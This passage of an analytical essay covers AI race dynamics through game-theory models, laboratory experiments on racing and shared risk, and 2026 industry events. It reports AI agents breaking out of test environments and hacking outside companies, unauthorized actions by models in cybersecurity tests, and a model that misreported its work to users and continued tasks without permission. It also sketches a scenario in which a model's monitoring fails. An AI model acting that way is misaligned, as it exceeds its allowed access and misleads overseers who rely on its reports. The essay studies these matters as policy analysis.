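The analysis so far assumes that each firm can see how capable its rival is. In practice, developers use new models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag between developing a model and deploying it. They assume that only deployed models are visible to rivals, earn profits or create danger.

Suppose both firms have agreed to keep to the safe pace, and each will race permanently if it catches the other cheating. A firm that secretly goes at full speed builds a lead until its rival finds out. If safety advances at half the maximum speed, a detection lag of 1 gives the cheating firm a lead of 0.5. The rival can then match its speed but can't close the gap.

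In the numerical example, honest pacing is worth 0.400. If the hazard is a constant 0.9 and the lag is 0.2, cheating is worth 0.372, so neither firm cheats. If the lag is 1, cheating is worth 0.410 and the agreement fails. At this hazard, pacing survives lags of up to about 0.61. If the hazard is below 0.5, pacing fails however short the lag is, and if the hazard is 1.0 or more, pacing can survive any lag.

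Firms in the middle region could therefore gain by revealing their internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting outside evaluators, such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, work inside the companies. This would shorten the lag and give a developer thinking of slowing down a better idea of whether its rivals were doing the same.

### If Anthropic paused alone

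On LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, people have argued about what would happen if Anthropic alone stopped developing stronger models. *Anthropic's Pause is the Most Expensive Alarm in Corporate History*, posted there on April 1, 2026, is a fictional news report about such a pause. In the story, the company keeps selling its existing models but stops training new ones, with no date for resuming. Within days, AI-related companies lose more than $800 billion in market value and five governments call for emergency negotiations.

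The usual objection to one developer slowing down is that a less careful company would take the lead. Anthropic itself has argued that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is," Lawfare reports. The same reasoning can apply to any leading company. When OpenAI slowed some of its work in August 2026, Nick Moës of The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, warned that OpenAI risked being "replaced by Anthropic," according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*.

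How much this matters depends on how much safer the pausing company is than its rivals and how much it makes them hurry. Suppose the careful entrant in the earlier example withdrew. Total risk would rise by 3.3 points if its presence hadn't made anyone hurry, but would fall slightly if its presence had added four points of risk by speeding everyone up.

Some supporters of a pause reply that it hardly matters which company leads. They argue that if alignment is easy, any leader will manage it, since none wants to lose control of its own AI, and that if it is extremely hard, even the most careful company will fail. This reply does not cover the cases in between, where a careful company would succeed and a careless one would not, and Anthropic's argument rests on those cases.

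#### Where the people and chips would go

In the story, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, invites Anthropic's staff to join his company, and several start interviewing at rival developers. One engineer leaves because he can't bear to sit idle while others build the technology. A pause meant to slow rivals would speed them up if enough researchers joined them.

The same could happen with computing power. Gan assumes that each developer keeps its own chips, but a company that stopped training might give up data center leases, which its rivals could take over. Suppose all of its chips went to the other two developers, giving each 50% more. In Gan's formulas, this has the same effect as raising their research share from 50% to 75%. Total risk would be about 66%, compared with 61% if the chips had stayed put. This is still below the original 75% because one of the three sources of danger is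 gone. But if only the leader's system were dangerous, the pause and transfer together would raise total risk from 75% to 79%.

In a reply to the story, Thomas Kwa expects Anthropic's safety research to collapse because the company could no longer afford the compute. The author answers that safety work on existing models should cost far less than training new ones, and guesses that Anthropic's products might stay competitive for six to 12 months at most. If that is right, the safety research would mostly survive a short pause, but an indefinite one would require another source of money.

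A leader's pause could also slow its rivals, because developers learn from each other's successes. Many had experimented with training models to reason step by step before OpenAI released o1 in 2024, but o1 showed how well the method could work. If rivals mostly follow the leader, they will progress more slowly when it stops showing them what works. Gan's model leaves out this effect because each developer in it makes its own discoveries.

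#### A pause as a signal

The main argument for a pause is that it could change what others do. In the story, losses of roughly $200 billion make it hard to dismiss Anthropic's warning as a publicity stunt. The story's author does not claim that a pause would solve the problem, and puts the chance of adequate legislation below 50% even if governments made a serious effort. The author argues only that a pause would have large effects, so people should not assume that rivals would carry on as before.

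A modest chance of bringing about a common rule could justify a pause. In the bad case above, the rivals get the chips, only the leader matters, and total risk rises to 79%. If the pause also had a 6% chance of bringing about a common rule that cut total risk to 6%, the expected risk would return to 75%. For a milder rule that delayed everyone by a year and cut total risk to 47%, the chance would have to be about 13%.

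Nobody knows whether the real chance is higher or lower than that. Skeptics on the forum think a pause is very unlikely to spread, and point out that a company can use this tactic only once. If the company pauses too early and everyone ignores it, it will have less influence later, when evidence of danger might be more convincing. A pause with a 10% chance of success now could be a mistake if waiting a year would raise the chance to 30%, unless the catastrophe came first.

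Several replies to the story therefore focus on evidence. In the story, Anthropic says only that its safety techniques are not yet adequate, and reporters wonder why it stopped. One critic considers this a failure and compares it to the OpenAI board's attempt to remove Altman in 2023, when the board's vague statement persuaded almost nobody. Other companies would have to see something that frightened them too.

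Kwa sketches a pause that he thinks could work. In his scenario, Anthropic has a two-month lead when it finds that its best model has dangerous goals and that its monitoring has failed. It spends several weeks trying cheaper fixes, while losing perhaps $2 billion a day in value. It learns through private contacts that rivals are seeing similar problems. It then has METR and the UK government's AI Security Institute review its evidence, presents the results to the other developers, and asks Congress to make everyone stop.

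In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, Kwa's version does two things that the original story does not. It persuades rivals that the hazard is higher than they thought, which may move them out of the region where racing is the only stable outcome. It also gives Anthropic a reason to expect them to reciprocate. Another reader proposes a private channel for the second purpose. Each chief executive could signal a willingness to discuss a pause, and the channel would connect them only if at least two had done so, so nobody would have to slow down first to find out whether a rival was interested.

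The partial pauses of summer 2026 provide a little real-world evidence. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August, after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Days earlier, Anthropic had said its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*). But at the start of September, Anthropic disclosed that it too had paused some training for several weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

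Anthropic's pause followed incidents with its own models in July, so it may not show restraint spreading from one company to its rival. Some people in the industry credited the open letter on pacing that employees of both companies had signed that month. If they are right, both companies were responding to the same letter.

OpenAI's pause was also hard for outsiders to interpret. *Will Anthropic slow down?* (Heath, 2026), written before Anthropic's disclosure, offers three explanations for why OpenAI was holding back its largest training run of this kind while Anthropic seemed not to be. Anthropic might have been better at alignment, its models might have been less capable and so not yet shown the same problems, or it might have seen warning signs and kept quiet. A rival deciding whether to follow OpenAI would have needed to know which was true.

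Neither pause tested what rivals would do if a leading developer stopped for long. Both companies kept working on other things, and Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, only weeks after announcing its pause.

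## Laboratory experiments on racing, shared losses and replaceable wrongdoers

Experimenters can repeat a small race in a laboratory and change one rule at a time, whereas nobody can rerun the summer of 2026 with longer pauses. Participants play for only a few pounds or euros, so the results are better evidence about which rules make people reckless than about how reckless a company would be.

### A race with a private setback

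The AI race experiments of 2026 derive from a game in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). Two teams race through a fixed number of steps toward a large prize. A team that skips safety avoids the cost of safety and moves *s* times as fast, but it may suffer a setback and lose everything it has earned. The chance of a setback is *p* for a team that always skips safety, and half of *p* for one that skips it half the time.

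Suppose the prize is close and dwarfs all other income. Unsafe teams reach it *s* times sooner than safe ones, but each loses its winnings with probability *p*. Two teams of the same type split the prize, so two safe teams earn more per unit of time than two unsafe ones if *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*. When unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast, that threshold is 33%. But an unsafe team takes the whole prize from a safe one, and teams in the model copy whichever strategy has been earning more. If both strategies are equally common, skipping safety earns more until *p* reaches 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 78%. Between 33% and 78%, teams therefore switch to skipping safety even though all would do better if all were safe.

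Han and colleagues call the region below 33% an "innovation zone", where safety rules would reduce welfare. They measure welfare by the teams' own earnings, so the threshold would be lower if a setback also hurt the public.

With more than two teams, the dilemma arises over a wider range of risks, because a reckless team is more likely to win. Han and colleagues also model a setback that affects all the teams. This changes nothing if the prize is close, but if it is far off, teams take more risks than when each bears its own setback.

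How common unsafe development is also depends on who competes with whom. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020), it is much rarer when a few developers compete with many others and most compete with only a few than when everyone competes with everyone. Frontier developers are few and mostly compete with all the others, so they are probably closer to the second case.

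### What people did in the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a version of this game online. Of 471 recruits, 340 finished. Each played a company racing against one other participant. In every round, a safe choice moved the company forward one step and an unsafe choice moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe choices also earned more immediately. If only one player chose unsafe, that player earned 2.4 units and the other earned 0.6. Each player earned 2 units if both chose unsafe and 1 if both chose safe. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, for an expected length of nine rounds. The player in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

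The winner's chance of a setback was its share of unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment. A setback wiped out everything the winner had earned in the race. The table gives the expected earnings of a player who makes the same choice in every round.

| This player's choice | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 59 | 5.4 |
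| Always unsafe, 10% maximum risk | 109 | 61 |
| Always unsafe, 60% maximum risk | 49 | 27 |
| Always unsafe, 90% maximum risk | 12 | 6.8 |

Being unsafe gives a higher payoff against a safe rival until the maximum risk reaches 51.5%, and against an unsafe rival until it reaches 92.1%. So only mutual unsafe play is stable below 51.5%, and only mutual safe play is stable above 92.1%. Both are stable between those two levels.

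Those thresholds apply to players who never change course, but the participants could change course. Against a rival who is always safe, one unsafe step in nine rounds wins the whole prize and, even in the 90% treatment, carries only a 10% risk of a setback. Complete safety is therefore never stable once players can mix safe and unsafe steps. Of the four simple strategies that Fernández Domingos and Han compare, the only stable one at 90% is to begin safely and then copy the rival. Against an unsafe rival, a player who does this stays half a step behind for the rest of the race, losing the prize but avoiding the setback. The player earns about 17 units, compared with 6.8 for matching the rival from the start.

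From the second round on, participants chose the unsafe option 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. People were no safer at 90% than at 60%, contrary to what Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before collecting data. This may be partly because the simple calculation allows either outcome at both risk levels. The 10% treatment came later and had a different mix of participants, 69% of whom were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% treatment. Its higher rate of unsafe play is statistically significant in a direct comparison but not after adjusting for participants' characteristics.

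The other prediction also failed. Before the race, participants chose among six gambles of increasing riskiness, and their choices did not predict how they raced.

The rival's last move did predict unsafe play. The odds that a participant would be unsafe were more than twice as high if the rival had just been unsafe. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Being ahead was associated with safer play after rounds in which both players had been safe, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After rounds in which the participant had been unsafe and the rival safe, the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han ran all of these analyses after their planned tests had found nothing, and they warn against reading the patterns as cause and effect.

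### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues put seven language models into the same game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026). Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. Humans averaged 56%, near the middle, but varied far more from one person to the next. Claude Opus 5 chose the unsafe option almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, a much sharper response to danger than people showed.

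This is weak evidence of how companies behave, because telling a model that its executive was a risk-taker instead of a cautious person raised unsafe play by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Some of the players may also not have understood the game. When Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly predicted how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time.

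They also ran races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano was unsafe in 16%, 27% and 22% of its decisions, and GPT-5.4-nano in 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither shows the steady rise in unsafe decisions with more players that Han and colleagues' model would suggest, but the payoffs also changed with the number of players, so the test can't separate the two effects.

### If the setback hit both players

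In both experiments, the setback can hit only a player who wins or ties. A loser keeps its earnings however reckless the winner was, so staying just behind the leader is a good way to stay safe. That position would not protect anyone in an AI catastrophe. The games therefore test how racing affects people's behavior, but not how the risk of a shared catastrophe affects it.

The payoffs above give some idea of what would change if either player's setback wiped out both. If the two risks were independent, a pair of unsafe players would each expect 68 × (1 − *p*)², where *p* is the maximum risk, and one who switched to safe play would expect 5.4 × (1 − *p*). Unsafe play would still be better up to a risk of 92.1%, as before, because the rival's risk shrinks both amounts in the same proportion. If both risks came from one cause, switching would not reduce the danger. The player would compare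 68 × (1 − *p*) with 5.4 × (1 − *p*) and stay unsafe at any risk short of certainty, which is the cancellation in Tan's model. With independent risks and *p* at 60%, the unsafe pair would expect 11 units each instead of 27, and neither would have a selfish reason to stop.

That calculation assumes selfish players. People might hold back out of concern for the other player, but neither experiment gave them a chance to show that concern.

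### Groups that lose everything together

A separate line of research, most of it meant to represent climate negotiations, studies shared losses without a race. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski and colleagues (2008) gave each member of a six-person group €40. In each of ten rounds, members could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, everyone lost what they had left with a probability of 10%, 50% or 90%.

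A member who pays a fair share of €20 is sure to keep €20 if the others do the same. If nobody pays, each can expect €36 when the risk is 10%, €20 when it is 50% and €4 when it is 90%, so the group clearly gains from reaching the target only at 90%. Five of the ten groups reached it at that risk, compared with one of ten at 50% and none at 10%. Greater shared danger therefore produced more restraint, but half of the groups still failed at the highest risk. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* later used the 90% version as the baseline for a study of groups whose members start with unequal amounts.

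Milinski's groups knew exactly how much they had to contribute to prevent a disaster. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested what happens when people don't know this. They put 400 German students into groups of ten and had them buy poker chips to prevent a disaster. Each student could buy ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

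When the threshold is known, self-interest is enough reason for each student to buy an equal share if the others do. An equal share is 15 chips, which cost €6. If the other nine buy theirs, a student who buys none saves €6 but loses €15.75. Eight of ten groups avoided the disaster, and in each of the two that failed, one student had bought far fewer chips than promised. When the size of the loss was uncertain, anywhere from €10 to €20, all ten groups avoided the disaster.

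Barrett and Dannenberg then made the threshold itself uncertain, anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. None of the 20 groups avoided disaster. Sixteen bought so few chips that disaster was certain, and the other four still faced a risk of at least 80%. Groups bought fewer than 80 chips on average, about half as many as when the threshold was known. The students had pledged about 16 each, slightly more than when the threshold was known, but bought about eight.

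Marginal risk explains the collapse. Within the uncertain range, one more chip lowers the probability of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, or €0.20 with the chip's ordinary benefit, but an expensive chip costs €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the group of ten. Each student therefore ignores the nine tenths of the benefit that goes to the others, just as a developer ignores its rivals' share of the hazard.

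If this is right, cooperation should return when the range is narrow enough for a single chip to matter. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. The table shows their results, as reported in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), alongside the value of one additional expensive chip to its buyer.

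| Where the threshold lies | Risk removed by one chip | Worth to the buyer | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 100 points, if it completes the total | €15.05 | 80% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 points | €1.55 | 40% |
| 140 to 160 | 5 points | €0.80 | 0% |
| 135 to 165 | 3.3 points | €0.55 | 0% |
| 100 to 200 | 1 point | €0.20 | 0% |

An expensive chip pays for itself only if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 16 chips, and groups began to succeed at about that width. AI developers face a very wide range. Even researchers who expect a catastrophe disagree about how capable a system must be to cause one, so a company can always hope that its next model is still below the threshold. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, firms can pace themselves because both know where the safety threshold is.

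Hurlstone and colleagues ran a newer test with 240 participants in groups of six, using almost the same game Milinski used. A group that fell short of the threshold lost 90% of its remaining money. When groups knew the threshold was $120, 90% reached it. When they knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, 30% reached $120.

But this drop doesn't show that cooperation broke down. With such a wide range, the six players together do best by paying in about $107 and accepting a 56% chance of disaster, because more safety costs more than it is worth to them. They paid $101 on average, close to that amount and nine times what the selfish calculation predicts. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, by contrast, the best total was 200 chips and groups fell far below it. Uncertainty about the threshold can therefore cause a disaster either because people stop cooperating or because full protection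 is too expensive even for people who cooperate well.

Hurlstone and colleagues also tested an early warning. Halfway through the game, some groups unexpectedly learned that the threshold lay between $84 and $156, and others that it lay between $108 and $132. Of the groups given the wider range, 40% reached $120, compared with 70% of those given the narrower range. With only ten groups in each set, even the larger improvement could be chance, although the narrower warning clearly raised payments in the second half of the game. Only two of the ten groups given that warning paid the $132 needed to be completely safe, which is $2 more per person than $120 when split equally.

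Better tests of AI systems might serve as a warning of this kind if they could show how close a model was to being dangerous. Judging by these results, the tests would have to be quite precise to change what competitors do.

### If I don't, someone else will

In the threshold games, people harm themselves along with the group. A third set of experiments examines whether people harm a third party more readily when their refusal might not prevent the harm.

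Falk and Szech (2013), in *Morals and Markets*, let participants earn money by allowing a laboratory mouse to die. When people decided alone, 46% accepted €10. In a market, a seller responsible for a mouse bargained with a buyer over how to divide €20, and the mouse died if they agreed. Of these sellers, 72% were willing to trade for €10 or less. The share was 76% in a larger market with nine sellers and seven buyers.

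The result can't be attributed to replacement alone because, unlike people choosing alone, sellers in the market also shared the guilt with a buyer, saw others trade and had several rounds to change their minds. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2023), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, attribute the decline to repetition rather than trading.

Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, isolated the effect of feeling that one's choice won't decide the outcome. They put participants into groups of eight, with eight mice, and all the mice died if anyone took the money. If each of the other seven members had the 46% chance of accepting seen in the first experiment, all seven would refuse only about 1.3% of the time. One person's refusal would then save about a tenth of a mouse on average, compared with a whole mouse for someone deciding alone.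 Significantly more people took the money in groups than alone. The same happened when the harm was to a charity, and the effect grew when participants repeated the experiment. People's beliefs about whether their choice would matter explained much of the difference.

This is a pure case of the weakest-link rule, and it shows why it is dangerous to use low marginal risk as an excuse. Each member's estimate of the others may be accurate, but the members make it accurate by acting on it.

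*The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023) tested the replacement argument by comparing selfish choices that another participant could make instead with choices that nobody else could make. Having a possible replacement made people more likely to act selfishly when there was no broad agreement that the act was wrong, but made no difference when there was. This suggests that the argument carries little weight for acts people already condemn, such as taking a bribe, and more where opinion is unsettled. Opinion on building frontier AI is surely unsettled, since many people regard it as admirable.

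A norm may still fail to prevent the harm. In *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2024) note that earlier experiments limited each trader to one trade, which kept a few unscrupulous people from making the trades that others refused. When they lifted this limit, moral restraint disappeared from the market entirely. The least scrupulous traders can then determine how much harm is done, even if most people would rather not take part.

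### From participants to company boards

In all three kinds of experiment, people's choices depended on what others did or were expected to do. Participants in the race responded to unsafe moves with unsafe moves of their own. Barrett and Dannenberg's students kept their pledges when they had reason to trust one another, and people in groups of eight refused less often when they expected someone else to accept. Attitudes to risk mattered much less. They did not predict unsafe play in the race and had no visible effect on how many chips Barrett and Dannenberg's students bought. A chief executive's caution may therefore poorly predict how the company will behave once a rival speeds up.

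The experiments found different effects of raising the risk. More of Milinski's groups acted when the risk was higher, but racers chose safety no more often at a 90% risk than at 60%. A likely reason is that a group could remove its danger by paying enough, while a racer who chose safety gave up the prize.

These experiments don't provide an estimate that anyone could apply to a company. Huber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, assigned more than 18,000 people to 45 different experiments on whether competition makes people behave worse. On average it did, slightly, but the results varied so much between designs that they warn against generalizing from any single experiment. The race and mouse experiments are single designs with unusual rules.

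Unlike anonymous students, the members of a company board know their rivals by name, meet them again and can be sued or shamed, which should discourage racing. They can also talk to their rivals. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that even simple messages about mood and expectations led groups to better outcomes, although they did not change the behaviour of committed free riders. But the prize is vastly larger than £2, and investors can replace directors who turn it down. The decision to race also passes through researchers, managers and directors, each of whom may believe that the project would go ahead without them. According to Falk, Neuber and Szech's result, that belief makes each of them more likely to go along.

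## What the AI industry shows about rivals filling the gap

Many people inside AI companies hold that belief. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed the 2026 open letter on pacing, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that the signatories think no lab can risk slowing down alone because of "intense competitive pressure." The belief is partly about how long rivals would take to reach the capability that a developer gave up by holding back. The current gaps between developers give a rough estimate, in months.

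### How far apart the developers are

Most measurements compare closed models, which a company runs on its own computers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Analysts take an open model's test score and check how much earlier a closed model reached it.

Epoch AI compares open-weight and closed models using an index that combines many tests into one score. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, or eight points. Eight points is about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was three months and seven points.

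*How far behind is open-source AI?* measures the gap using the index of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. In mid-2026 the best open model, GLM-5.2, matched GPT-5.4, which had come out 3.4 months earlier. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks instead and finds that the size of the gap depends on whether the test questions are public.

| Measure | Lag of the best open-weight models |
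|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index, earlier estimate | 3 months |
| Epoch AI's index, since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Artificial Analysis's index, mid-2026 | 3.4 months |
| Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

Followers' lag is longer on private tests, possibly because developers can tune a model to do well on questions they have seen. If so, the indices understate the lag.

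The lag also varies over time. On the Artificial Analysis index, the widest gap on record is 9.8 months, for V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. On the 17 benchmarks, the gap was narrowest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. The widest gap by one method and the narrowest by the other are thus about a month apart, so a lag measured on any one date is a poor guide to the lag on the next.

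There is less evidence on the gaps among closed developers, but the open-weight figures set an upper limit on the leader's margin. As long as at least two closed developers are ahead of every open model, the leader's margin over the second must be smaller than its margin over the best open model. On Epoch AI's index, that puts its lead over the second at less than about four months on average. But these comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test, so a company that keeps its best model to itself could be further ahead than they show.

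Computing power offers another way to estimate a gap. Gan assumes that every developer's compute doubles every six months. If three developers held hypothetical shares of 40%, 30% and 20% of the compute at the frontier, the third would have half the leader's compute, which is what the leader had six months earlier. The second would have three quarters of the leader's compute, putting it two and a half months behind. Even real shares would be only a rough guide, because companies divide their chips differently between customers and research.

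### From a gap to a delay

A leader that stops can delay the frontier only by the length of its lead, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, and a company in third place can't delay it at all.

The lead also changes hands. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that Anthropic drew attention in April 2026 with a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws, and that OpenAI said in September that its GPT-6 Astra surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models. Suppose three developers each lead a third of the time, by two months on average. Removing one of them would then delay the frontier by an average of two thirds of a month, or about three weeks. If only the leading system is dangerous, a month's delay lowers total risk by about two percentage points in Gan's baseline, so removing one developer would lower it by about 1.3 points.

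By this estimate, rivals would fill the gap within weeks or a few months, so the replacement argument is mostly right about capability. It is less clearly right about risk, because it covers only when the capability arrives and omits any danger the absent developer's own systems would have added.

A rival that filled the gap would probably have similar problems. After OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, Anthropic and Meta separately reported that their own models had behaved similarly during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute documented 19 unauthorized actions by models during cybersecurity tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

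The three-week estimate also assumes that rivals would keep up their present speed without the leader. A four-month lag shows how quickly a company can reproduce an advance that another has already made, and making the advance first may take much longer. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, says open models are in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. If the closed developers stopped, open ones might reach today's frontier in four months and then slow down.

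### How a leader pulls its rivals forward

Followers learn from a leader by reading what it publishes and seeing from its products which methods are worth trying. They can also use distillation, in which a company sends a rival's model a large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This gives the follower much of the rival model's ability without the research that created it. The most direct route is to steal the model itself or the algorithms used to train it.

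The AI Futures Project argues that slowing American developers would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to distill and less to steal. It puts the American lead at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from American models and algorithms.

The group's two estimates imply that between a third and two thirds of Chinese developers' present speed comes from following American ones. A follower that is four months behind and needs twelve months to catch up must be moving at a third of its former speed, and one that is eight months behind must be moving at two thirds. This conclusion depends on the twelve-month figure, which is a judgment rather than a measurement.

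It also describes a halt by every American company. If only one stopped, Chinese developers could go on distilling the others' models. If the second American company is two months behind the first, losing the first sets back the best available source by only two months. Copying therefore weakens the replacement argument a good deal when all the leading companies slow down, but only slightly when one does.

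Axios reports that American companies and officials nevertheless worry that slowing down would hand the lead to China, where open-weight models are closing the gap. Whether the gap is closing depends on the starting date of the comparison. It has shrunk since the end of 2024 on the Artificial Analysis index, but Epoch AI's more recent average gap is a month longer than its earlier one. The AI Futures Project responds that the United States could speed up again if China were about to take the lead. That would limit an American slowdown to about a year unless China joined it.

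The AI Futures Project considers American companies far from secure against theft by a foreign state, so a company that races to a very powerful system may end up building it for its rivals as well. Suppose the United States would lead by six months at full speed, with a 50% chance that China steals the leading model and wipes out the lead. The expected lead is three months. If American companies instead gave up two months to improve security, and that cut the chance of theft to 20%, the expected lead would be 80% of four months, or 3.2 months, slightly more than at full speed. If the same two months cut the chance of theft only to 40%, the expected lead would fall to 2.4 months, so slowing down increases the expected lead only if security improves fast enough.

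### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

According to Axios, Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026 that Claude Mythos, a model it had not yet released, had learned by itself to attack widely used software through flaws that nobody had noticed for almost 20 years. The company restricted access to the preview version instead of selling it to everyone.

Its rivals kept releasing models. Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash on May 19, six weeks later, according to Epoch AI's records. In a cybersecurity action plan published by the end of April, OpenAI predicted that advanced cyber capability would not stay with a few American labs for long, and called for wider access to defensive tools.

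OpenAI reached a comparable point within four months. On August 7 it announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its upcoming Astra model, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI defines that level as the ability to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI probably needed less than four months to match Mythos, since Astra may be well beyond the Mythos preview, and OpenAI had already disclosed on July 21 that its agents had broken out of a test environment and into at least two outside companies. Measured between public statements, Anthropic's lead in this one area lasted less than four months, which is consistent with the limit from Epoch AI's index.

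OpenAI copied the form of Anthropic's release, giving GPT-6 Astra first to a limited set of organizations on September 3. But it promised the model to paying ChatGPT customers "in the coming days," as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports. It restricted only the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers.

It is hard to know how much of this caution came from Anthropic's example. OpenAI's own safety rules called for extra safeguards at the critical level. Axios reports that the Mythos disclosure pushed the Trump administration into acting as a gatekeeper for the industry, and that by August both companies faced a voluntary federal review. One company's restraint may therefore have affected its rival mainly by alarming officials, an effect that the models of racing developers leave out.

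Restricting Mythos probably protected Anthropic's lead for a while, because rivals can't distill a model they can't query. But every competitor learned from the announcement that a model could do this kind of work, and the restriction did nothing to prevent someone from stealing the model from Anthropic's servers.

There is also no comparison case, because nobody can observe what Google and OpenAI would have released that spring and summer if Anthropic had put Mythos on general sale. Gemini 3.5 Flash was very likely in development before April 7, so its release date is almost no evidence of how Google responded.

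### GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026

OpenAI next held back a finished model. On September 28, 2026, it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

The fullest account is the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, for which Zeff (2026) interviewed Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help, but Jain said it was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. Jain said it was also more likely to continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

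The gap in OpenAI's releases was short. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company launched GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. That was seven weeks after it cancelled GPT-6.1 and eleven weeks after it released GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.1 was due in October, so customers waited about two to seven weeks longer than planned for a better Astra model. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

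| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| August 7 | Announced that it was slowing Astra |
| August 28 | Restarted its large training run |
| September 3 | Began releasing GPT-6 Astra |
| September 28 | Confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra |
| November 17 | Released GPT-6.2 Astra |

Seven weeks is too short to tell whether rivals filled the gap. Any model a competitor released in October or early November was almost certainly in training before September 28. A competitor could have brought a launch forward by a few weeks to exploit OpenAI's absence, but it could hardly have trained a new frontier model in that time. Some competitors might also have followed OpenAI's example and cancelled a model without telling anyone.

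OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra also left little gap for rivals to fill. GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale, and OpenAI had released two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, only the week before. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) describes the company's pace at the time as "breakneck."

### Delaying a release and delaying research

OpenAI shelved a product in September but did not say it was slowing the research behind it. According to Zeff, the company turned to the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable. Anthropic also kept building stronger systems after restricting the Mythos preview, and by August the AI Security Institute had tested Mythos 5.

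The difference matters for total risk because the two kinds of delay remove different dangers. Holding back a release keeps a model away from criminals and from rivals who would distill it. But the company can still use the model to speed up its own research, and the model can still misbehave inside the company, as OpenAI's agents did in July. In the models of Gan and of the AI Futures Project, the important date is when someone builds the most capable systems, and cancelling a release may not delay that date. It could even bring the date forward if the company uses the spare computing power for training.

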